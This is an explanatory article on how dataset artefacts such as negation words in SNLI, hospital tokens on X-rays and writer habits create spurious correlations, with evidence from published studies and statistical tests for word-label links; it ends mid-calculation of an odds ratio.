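# How dataset artefacts create spurious correlations and how model errors reveal them

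## What are dataset artefacts and spurious correlations?

A dataset artefact is a pattern that links a superficial property of the examples in a dataset to their labels because of how people made the data. This link is a spurious correlation because it holds in the dataset but is not part of the task. Machine-learning models learn from whatever predicts the label, so a model can learn the spurious correlation instead of the ability that the dataset's makers wanted to teach.

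The standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces this premise from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI): "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A crowd worker, someone paid to do small tasks online, wrote three hypotheses for it. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The one labelled "neutral", which the premise leaves open, is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

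Someone who sees only that last sentence can guess its label. The word "not" hints at contradiction, because denying something is an easy way to write a false sentence. "Nobody" gives the same hint. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) counted 52 SNLI hypotheses with the word "Nobody", and all 52 were contradictions. But a hypothesis with that word doesn't have to be a contradiction, since "Nobody is in the street" follows from "The street is empty".

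### Labelled data and training

SNLI is a labelled dataset, a collection of inputs paired with the answers a model should give. Annotators supply or check these answers, and the answer recorded as correct for each input is its gold label. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how SNLI was made. About 2,500 workers read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one alternative that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, which produced 570,152 sentence pairs.

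For most pairs, the label is the one the writer intended. For about a tenth of them, four more workers gave a judgement, and the gold label is the answer that at least three of the five people chose. Sometimes only three agreed. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three people called the pair neutral, one an entailment and one a contradiction, so the dataset records "neutral" as the correct answer. About 2% of the checked pairs had no majority and have no gold label.

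A feature is any property of the input that a model might use. Some are surface features, which a program can compute without doing the task: the number of words, the presence of "nobody", the source of a file. The core feature is the information that is meant to settle the label, which in NLI is how the meanings of the two sentences relate. Ordinary training has no notion of this difference. It adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make the average error over the n training examples as small as possible:

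(1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its gold label, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. A rule that works for most examples can lower the average loss even if it is wrong about the rest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied texts, gives models an incentive to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. In the training set that Sagawa and colleagues used, 1,521 entailments contain one of the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 67,376 entailments without such a word, 11,158 contradictions with one and 57,498 contradictions without. About 16% of contradictions therefore contain one of these words, against about 2% of entailments. Leaving neutral pairs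 aside, a model that predicts contradiction whenever one of the words appears is right 11,158 times and wrong 1,521 times. The rule doesn't help with the great majority of contradictions, which contain no such word, so a model that did well overall would need other cues too, legitimate or not.

To find out whether a model has learned anything beyond its training examples, researchers hold some data back for testing, usually by splitting one collection at random. SNLI, for example, has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. A test set collected in the same way as the training data is called in-distribution, and it normally contains the same artefacts.

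### Artefact, shortcut and failure

It takes separate evidence to show that a correlation exists in the data, that a model relies on it, and that errors follow when the correlation changes. People often confuse these three claims.

The artefact belongs to the data. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, define it without reference to any model. Let f(x) be 1 if an input x has some feature and 0 if it does not. Then f is an artefact if f(x) correlates with the label in the distribution that the training data came from, but not in an ideal distribution that represents the task itself. One of their cases is a set of film reviews in which the reviewer sometimes gives a mark such as 8/10. The mark gives away the sentiment that a model is supposed to infer from the prose. (What should count as "spurious" is a matter of dispute;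 in statistics, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes, the word usually means non-causal.)

A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. A model that uses one fails when the correlation is weaker, absent or reversed in new data. This change is one form of distribution shift, the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

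A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference between an artefact in the data, a shortcut that a model learns from it, and a visible failure. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the pictures by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, so the shortcut caused no visible failure there. When the shapes appeared in other positions, accuracy fell to chance. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut, even though the artefact would still have been in its training data.

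Text datasets can also contain shortcuts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews deliberately filtered to keep only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not. A model trained on this set learns to predict "positive" from the mention of ambiance. That rule would make no errors on held-out reviews filtered in the same way. Only the kinds of reviews that the filter removed, positive ones that do not mention ambiance and negative ones that do, can expose it.

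The clearest evidence that a model does not always learn an artefact as a shortcut comes from data with planted correlations. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports five planted correlations in the training data of audio classifiers. The models learned four of them as shortcuts but not the fifth.

Crowd-written data such as SNLI are less tidy. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa, a language model, further on SNLI. A version given only part of each input still reached 70% accuracy, which shows that the dataset contains artefacts a model can use. The version given both sentences reached 91%. They then took test examples that either the partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise to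 change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. For instance, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding one through the Sahara, which turns the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from a contradiction into an entailment.

A model that ignored the premise would give its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa gave the new correct label for roughly 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs, but for only 42% of those that had changed from neutral to entailment. These results are evidence that RoBERTa makes substantial use of the premise, but they don't show that it avoids shortcuts. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and reached the more mixed conclusion that models with access to the full input may still rely on cues in one part of it, depending on the task and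 the data.

Researchers only partly understand why some correlations become shortcuts and others don't. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, studied this by varying one condition at a time with artificial data. When the true rule was easy to learn, networks under ordinary training learned it until about 99% of the training data carried the spurious correlation. When the true rule was complicated, networks relied more on the spurious feature, and small networks did so more than larger ones. When noise made it impossible to get every answer right from the core feature, larger networks relied on the spurious feature more than small ones, especially if few examples broke the correlation. The experiments used small networks and two-dimensional points, so the 99% figure should not be applied to language or images. The broader finding, that the outcome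 depends on the data, the model and the training method together, is more likely to hold in other settings.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a multilingual language model to tell real Urdu news from fake. The model was 92.9% accurate on the fifth of the dataset held out for testing. On a second dataset, half real and half fake, it was 50.1% accurate, because it labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. In the training data, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, while in the second dataset both kinds average around 160 to 170. Haroon concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake.

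That explanation fits, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because the two datasets also differ in topic and collection method. When Haroon cut every article in the first dataset to 50 words before training, accuracy on that dataset's own test split fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%. Haroon did not test the model trained on shortened articles on the second dataset, which would have been more informative. A collapse in accuracy on new data is good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does not identify the shortcut or prove that one exists.

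### From image collections to language models

Computer-vision researchers worried about such collapses well before the NLI findings. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Each collection had a recognisable look, although most of their makers had aimed for variety. Even when given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, a classifier identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

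They also trained classifiers to find images with cars, each using one of six collections. Each classifier's score was its average precision, which measures how well it ranks images with cars above images without. The mean score was 53.4% when the test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from the others. Artefacts may not explain the whole gap, since some collections are easier than others. For example, a classifier for people trained on ImageNet, one of the six, scored better on average on the other collections than on ImageNet itself.

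Bowman and colleagues built SNLI partly in response to flaws in earlier data. They observed that partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns into an earlier NLI dataset, so they had people write every hypothesis. In 2018 it became clear that people introduce such patterns too. Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, and it labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues got 69% with a different model, and found that using only the hypotheses beat always choosing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets they tested.

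Gururangan and colleagues also ran three strong NLI systems on the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The best system fell from 86.5% on the full SNLI test set to 72.7% on these examples. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts. The drop suggests some reliance, though examples with no giveaway words may also be inherently harder. And 72.7% is far above the zero that the hypothesis-only classifier scores on the same examples by construction, so the systems were probably using some information from the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger later found for RoBERTa.

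In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues gave a general account of what they called "shortcut learning", drawing on cases from vision, language and other areas. One network recognised cows on grass but missed them elsewhere. A pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and did badly on scans from new hospitals. They defined a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Because the definition includes the failure, it is awkward to apply to a shortcut that nobody has caught yet, which is the case a developer most needs to worry about. They also argued that collecting far more data does not by itself remove the opportunities for shortcuts.

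Language models have changed a great deal since then, but people still score them against gold labels, sometimes the same ones. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reused SNLI and MultiNLI to evaluate large language models. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts, each with a small true-or-false test that a program can run on any input. Developers also train chatbots partly on preference data, where the label records which of two answers a person liked better. A surface feature such as answer length can correlate with that label too.

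## How does building a labelled dataset tie labels to surface features?

Artefacts usually come from ordinary decisions about who writes the examples, what instructions the writers get and where the examples of each class are collected. Collecting more data in the same way seldom weakens them. If MultiNLI were ten times as large, it would have about ten times as many contradictions with a negation word, and their share would still be about 16%. A builder has to change the process, or at least record enough about it for someone to check later whether the label correlates with the writer, the scanner or the origin of the file.

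### Writing text to fit a label

Gururangan and colleagues traced SNLI's artefacts to quick ways workers found to write a sentence for a given label. They compared how often each word occurs under each label with how often it would if words and labels were unrelated. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are unusually common in entailed hypotheses, probably because workers substituted them for specific words in the premise, such as "dog", "guitar" or "beach". Workers also seem to have replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail that the premise doesn't confirm or rule out, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", or a reason for what someone is doing. For contradictions, they used negation or named something that didn't fit the scene. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably common because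 so many premises describe photographs of dogs.

Hypothesis length also correlates with the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments, although each label makes up only about a third of the data. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote many entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. This supports their suggestion, but such hypotheses are too rare to explain the whole difference in length. The correlation is weaker in MultiNLI, possibly because its premises come from more varied sources.

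The dataset is hard to repair because workers used many different strategies, so even the most telling words are fairly rare. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would create a new artefact, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences. Gururangan and colleagues thought it better to balance such words across the labels. SNLI still has its old cues, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists negation words as the top ones for contradiction.

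Language models given the same task produce similar and often stronger patterns. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to several models from 2023 and analysed the output of three: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. In GPT-4's roughly 134,000 training pairs, the word "swimming" appears 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions, so about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. In the matching part of SNLI, the most frequent word that strongly signals contradiction is "sleeping", which appears only 1,747 times. A classifier given only the hypotheses was right 86–96% of the time on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

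Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels in GPT-4's data, 93% in SNLI and 84% in Mistral's data. Checking labels one at a time doesn't catch an artefact, because even if every sentence about swimming is labelled a contradiction, each of those labels can be correct. Recording whether the writer knew the label in advance would let researchers compare sentences written to fit a given label with sentences that annotators labelled afterwards.

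### Instructions and sample items

Some of the workers' habits may have come from SNLI's guidelines, which gave an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment, and phrases of purpose like "to catch a stick" are typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. But they had no comparison group that wrote without it, and workers captioning photographs of dogs might have used "animal" anyway.

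Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, made a similar comparison for two other tasks. They asked graduate students to write questions from the instructions of two existing datasets, with or without the sample items. In the task about the duration of events, 68% of questions written with samples used the wording "how long", compared with 38% of those written without. In the other task, which tests whether a reader can work out who or what a phrase refers to, "What is the name" made up 32% of questions with samples and 8% without. Only ten people took part, but the effect is large and in the same direction in both tasks.

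Parmar and colleagues also examined 14 published benchmarks, most of them for question answering. For each one, they found the most common word pattern in the samples included in the workers' instructions, then searched for it in the data. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 60% of the examples that workers wrote. In the part of the MC-TACO benchmark that deals with durations, all three samples were "how long" questions, as were 88% of the collected questions. Some patterns were even more common in the collected data than in the samples. Questions asking for a name made up 36% of the samples for the Quoref benchmark and 57% of its training set.

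A popular wording becomes an artefact when it appears more often with one label than with others. This is more likely when the annotation guidelines show one sample sentence per label, as SNLI's did. A popular phrase such as "How long" may not reveal which answer is correct, in which case it mainly makes the data narrower than the task.

Narrow data can still mislead people about what a model can do. DROP is a benchmark of questions that need arithmetic, and its dominant pattern is "how many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns". When Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on questions with this pattern, it scored 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on those without it. After training on all the questions, the scores were 76.0 and 78.9. So the other questions weren't harder, and the model had done badly on them because it hadn't been trained on them. Across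 seven datasets with full training sets, smaller models of that period scored about 7% lower on examples without the dominant pattern, and larger ones about 3% lower.

Hiring more workers under the same instructions would produce more of the same wording. Adding a few samples to the instructions would not be enough either, because the datasets in which workers amplified the pattern had relatively many samples. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker different samples, drawn at random from a varied and growing pool. If the builder also records which samples each worker saw, anyone can later test whether they influenced the writing.

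Sample items can also influence the words language models write. "There" opens the entailed sentence in SNLI's guidelines. It appears 16,707 times in Mistral's data, 99% of them in entailments, though it isn't one of the main give-away words in SNLI itself. Two of Llama's give-away words for neutral sentences, "Someone" and "catch", appear in the prompt's neutral example. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that "There" was copied from the prompt, but they didn't run the models without the examples.

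### A few people who write most of the data

Dataset builders often have a small group of reliable workers write thousands of examples each, so those workers' personal habits shape much of the dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that recorded who wrote each example. They trained the language model BERT on each dataset twice, once with the writer's ID added to every example and once without.

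| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |

The writer's ID is irrelevant to the right answer, so any gain from including it must come from the writers' habits. For instance, if one person usually negates the premise to contradict it and another usually changes the location, a model given the writer's ID can use these clues better. The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), but the gains on the other two datasets are less likely to be.

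A model can identify an example's writer without an explicit ID if the text is distinctive enough. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers in each dataset. They measured its performance with F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. BERT's F1 scores for these writers were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 on MultiNLI. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and BERT recognised that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8.

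They then tested BERT on examples by writers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of held-out writers. Results for the other two datasets were mixed, with accuracy dropping for roughly half the groups.

A drop in accuracy on new writers' questions could mean only that those questions are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10–30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just harder, this shouldn't have helped much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. On MultiNLI it hardly changed, so differences in difficulty probably explain most of the variation there.

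More data can dilute this kind of artefact only if they come from more writers. Keeping an anonymous writer ID for each example takes almost no effort and lets the builder use different writers for the training and test sets, as Geva and colleagues advise.

A dataset written by one language model in effect has a single writer. Using several models may help less than using several people. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiments, classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on the human-written SNLI, so the models probably share some writing patterns.

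### Classes that come from different places

A common problem in image datasets is that examples of one class come mostly from one source. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from two American hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They scored each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate alone and got an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

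A neural network trained on the combined X-rays scored 0.931 on a combined test set. On X-rays from a single hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It scored 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. Much of the combined score therefore seems to have come from telling the two hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues trained another network that identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Using X-rays from a single hospital doesn't solve it either. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell ward X-rays from emergency-department ones, and 41.1% of the ward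 patients had pneumonia labels, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the files from one of them had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images.

To test whether unequal pneumonia rates cause the problem, Zech and colleagues drew several samples of equal size from the two hospitals. Pneumonia made up 5% of every sample, and only its split between the hospitals changed. With equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there had pneumonia labels. Still, this is unusually good evidence of cause, because the researchers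 changed the artefact and kept the rest of the sampling the same. It also suggests a remedy: sampling so that each class makes up the same share of every source.

In early COVID-19 datasets, the positive and negative X-rays came from separate collections, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on these data lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the network's predictions shifted much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

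DeGrave and colleagues expected networks trained on a second dataset, whose X-rays all came from the Valencia region, to do better on images from elsewhere, but these networks also did badly. The dataset's positive images came from one repository and its negatives from another, collected at different times and from different sets of hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks designed to detect particular cues to an image's class. It found that sharpness and contrast differed between the classes in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives. The two studies' findings are compatible because the Spanish negatives came from a different repository, and a dataset without sharpness and contrast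 cues can still contain others.

DeGrave and colleagues want dataset builders to routinely report the hospital, patient characteristics and image processing. Those records would let others test or control for an artefact, though they wouldn't remove it. Text has the same problem when a collection of prompt attacks (inputs meant to make a chatbot break its rules) contains no harmless prompts, so a developer has to get those from another source.

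A label can become tied to a surface feature even when nobody deliberately chooses where a class's examples come from. The image benchmark PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs that its makers gathered automatically from Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found a source tag on about a fifth of them. An older type of image classifier had learned to use the tag to identify horses. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classification changed from car to horse. Nobody had noticed the artefact for almost a decade. Collecting more photographs from Flickr would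 presumably have added more tagged pictures, but recording each picture's photographer or original page would have made the pattern easier to spot.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, built such links on purpose. They started with breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients and labelled image slices by whether they contained a tumour. Then they chose the training and validation images so that the label matched an unrelated property. In one version, all the tumour images came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and all the tumour-free ones from 3-tesla scanners. The test patients were selected at random, without the planted link. The table gives the range of accuracy over two types of neural network, and the range for "no planted link" also covers three sizes of training set.

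| Property tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No planted link | 71–79% | 77–82% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |
| Patient's ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Scanner's field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |

Won and colleagues repeated the experiments on field strength and orientation ten times with different patients and got the same collapse. Type of surgery did little harm, perhaps because it is hard to see in an image. Visibility to people isn't a reliable guide, though, because the networks relied almost completely on the difference between 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla images, which Won and colleagues report that nobody can see by eye. Someone building a dataset would miss this difference if they inspected only the images, but could find it by checking the scanner settings.

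### One class made by a machine or by editing

A builder who needs false, harmful or fake examples often has a machine write them or makes them by altering genuine ones. Any trace this leaves in the examples then correlates with the label. In HaluEval, a benchmark of invented answers, ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and they tend to be longer than the true ones. In SpurBreast, a simple edit had a similar effect. The tumour images were upright and the tumour-free images were upside down, so the networks learned to detect the orientation instead of the tumour.

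Editing can also happen before the builder gets the data. Many of the positive COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues used were figures from publications, and some had arrows or other annotations that never appeared on the negatives. Marks like these can also affect a model that has learned without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a model trained on a large collection of medical images to represent similar ones in similar ways. The model represented COVID-positive X-rays as alike partly because they had the same kind of text on them. A classifier built on this model could end up relying on that text too.

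Even a change applied to every image can mark one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a neural network that accepts only square images, so they added filled borders to the others to make them square. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, because aeroplane photographs have sky at the edges. The network learned to use the blue border to identify aeroplanes, and its output changed markedly when the researchers filled the borders differently.

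There is less direct evidence on machine-written text. Proebsting and Poliak's models wrote all three classes, so their study doesn't measure what happens when a machine writes only one. But GPT-4 and Mistral each repeated one phrase more than 10,000 times ("swimming in a pool" and "sitting on a bench"), and phrases like that would make a machine-written class easy to identify if people wrote all the others. Newer models may repeat themselves less. Dataset builders can also get machine-written text without asking for it. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33–46% of the crowd workers on one summarisation task used a language model.

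If only one class goes through a procedure, generating more examples the same way preserves the link between the label and the features the procedure introduces. Putting both classes through it is better, for example by turning half the images of each class upside down or having the same model rewrite both the true and the false answers. Some differences may remain, since a model might rewrite true and false answers differently. To make these differences traceable, a dataset builder can keep each original with its edited version and record the model's name and version, the prompt and the settings.

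### Associations in the world and in people's judgements

Some correlations exist before anyone builds a dataset. Doctors treat pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, by putting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues note that X-rays labelled with pneumothorax in the NIH data often show such a tube. A network could learn to look for the tube, which is easier to see, and then miss the condition in untreated emergency patients. Portable scanners raise a similar concern because hospitals use them for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, who are more likely to have pneumonia. Zech and colleagues suggest both possibilities but did not test them.

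Labelling decisions can strengthen the correlation or create it. At Mount Sinai, a program assigned the pneumonia labels by reading radiologists' reports, and it counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The NIH's labelling was stricter. Part of the gap between Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% and the NIH's 1.2% may therefore reflect different labelling criteria, as well as how ill the patients were.

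The same two causes can tie the word "gay" to the label "toxic" in a collection of online comments. Many of the comments may use the word as an insult, or annotators may be quicker to call a comment toxic when it contains the word. Adding harmless comments that mention gay people would help if insults were the cause, but much less if annotators mislabelled the new comments. Having language models write the examples doesn't necessarily remove social associations. Proebsting and Poliak found that words for men were associated with words for violence, work and physical activity both in SNLI and in versions written by language models.

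More data can't be expected to weaken a correlation that exists in the world, and data from a new place may contain it too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex from X-rays taken at hospitals outside their training data. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut in both, and a test at the new hospital would not reveal it. Records about the patient and when the X-ray was taken are more useful here than a larger sample. If a dataset notes whether each X-ray came before or after treatment, researchers can test a pneumothorax detector on untreated patients alone. When labels are judgements, dataset builders can keep each annotator's answer as well as the majority label, so that others can check whether annotators disagree about comments containing a certain word.

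## How is a feature's correlation with the label measured?

A feature correlates with a label if the label is more or less common among examples with the feature than among examples in general. These frequencies are easy to count, but it is harder to decide whether a difference could be due to chance. Ranking thousands of features is also harder, because the usual measures put quite different features at the top.

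### How a small habit skews the data

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple model of how people's habits create an artefact. In the model, a task has two labels, 0 and 1, and a person draws examples from an ideal source in which some feature appears equally often with each label. The feature might be the word "amazing" in film reviews, with label 1 for positive reviews. (Gardner and colleagues think this balance is the right ideal for every language-understanding task, which others dispute.) Whenever an example has the feature and label 0, such as a negative review containing "amazing", the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Every example that isn't discarded goes into the dataset.

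Half of the examples drawn with the feature have label 1, and the person keeps them all. The other half have label 0, and the person keeps only a fraction 1 − r of them. Among the examples with the feature that end up in the dataset, the share with label 1 is therefore

p(y = 1 | feature) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share 1/(2 − r) is 0.5 if r = 0, about 0.53 if r = 0.1, and 1 if r = 1, meaning the person discards every mismatched example. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way only brings the observed share closer to 1/(2 − r).

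Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough description of the sentences people write. They don't suggest that people really produce them by drawing and discarding sentences.

The observed share, p̂, varies by chance around 1/(2 − r). For n examples with the feature, its variance is p(1 − p)/n, which here comes to

(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² · n)

The paper squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which seems to be a slip. At r = 0, the squared fraction would give a variance of 1/(16n), but the share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin has a variance of 1/(4n). The slip doesn't affect the test below, which uses the standard formula.

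### Testing whether a correlation could be chance

The test compares p̂ with p₀, the share one would expect if the feature had nothing to do with the label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The z-statistic is the difference between the two shares, measured in standard errors. If r = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.5, the expected share is 0.526. With 100 occurrences of the word, z is about 0.53, which often comes up by chance. With the same r and 10,000 occurrences, z is about 5.3.

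For a single word, a z above 2.33 would be significant at the 0.01 level. But Gardner and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary of SNLI, about 28,000 words, so around 280 would pass by luck even if no word had any real link to the label. They therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and raises the threshold for z to about 4.96. If a writer discards one mismatched example in ten (r = 0.1), a word reaches this threshold, on average, at roughly 8,900 occurrences, compared with about 2,000 for a single uncorrected test. Most words are too rare for the test to detect a bias of this size.

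SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is a third. Even with the strict threshold, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words that correlated with a label, many more than earlier work had suggested. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These three words fit the writing habits and sample sentences described earlier. Words with high scores are often very common and only slightly more likely to appear with one label than with the others. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Gardner and colleagues counted a word twice if it appeared twice in one example, and the two appearances aren't independent evidence.

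Because z grows with the square root of n, the number of significant words depends heavily on the size of the dataset. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the test on a random 24% of SNLI's training data, far fewer words were significant, although the same people had written the sentences in the same way. A small dataset can therefore appear to have fewer artefacts than it does. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) tested about 5,000 statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible, found that only 83 of 3,852 words correlated with a label, and concluded that the dataset has relatively few artefacts. However, the test would miss weaker correlations. With so many words tested, a word that occurs 100 times would be significantly correlated with plausibility only if at least about 41% of the statements containing it were plausible, compared with about 22% of all the statements.

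Fang and colleagues set p₀ to each label's share of the whole dataset, which is essential when some labels are more common than others. If they had used 0.5, most of the common words would have seemed to predict "implausible", because most statements have that label.

The test also works on machine-written text. *FinNLI* (2025), a dataset of financial language inference, includes hypotheses written by Llama. Words such as "may", "might" and "influence" had high z-statistics for the neutral label. These statistics fell after z-filtering, a method from *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022). Z-filtering builds a new dataset in batches and leaves out examples containing features that already correlate with a label. Some of the fall may only reflect the smaller number of examples, so it helps to check whether p̂ has also moved closer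 to p₀.

### Measuring how strong a correlation is

Since z depends on both the strength of a correlation and the amount of data, researchers also use measures that separate the two. The simplest use only four counts, such as the numbers of contradictions and entailments in MultiNLI with and without a negation word.

Precision is the share of examples with the feature that have the label. Leaving neutral pairs aside, 11,158 of the 12,679 pairs with a negation word are contradictions, or 88%. Coverage is the share of examples with the label that have the feature, here 16%. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature under the label with the odds of finding it elsewhere:

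(11,158 / 57,498) / (1,521 / 67,376) ≈ 8.6

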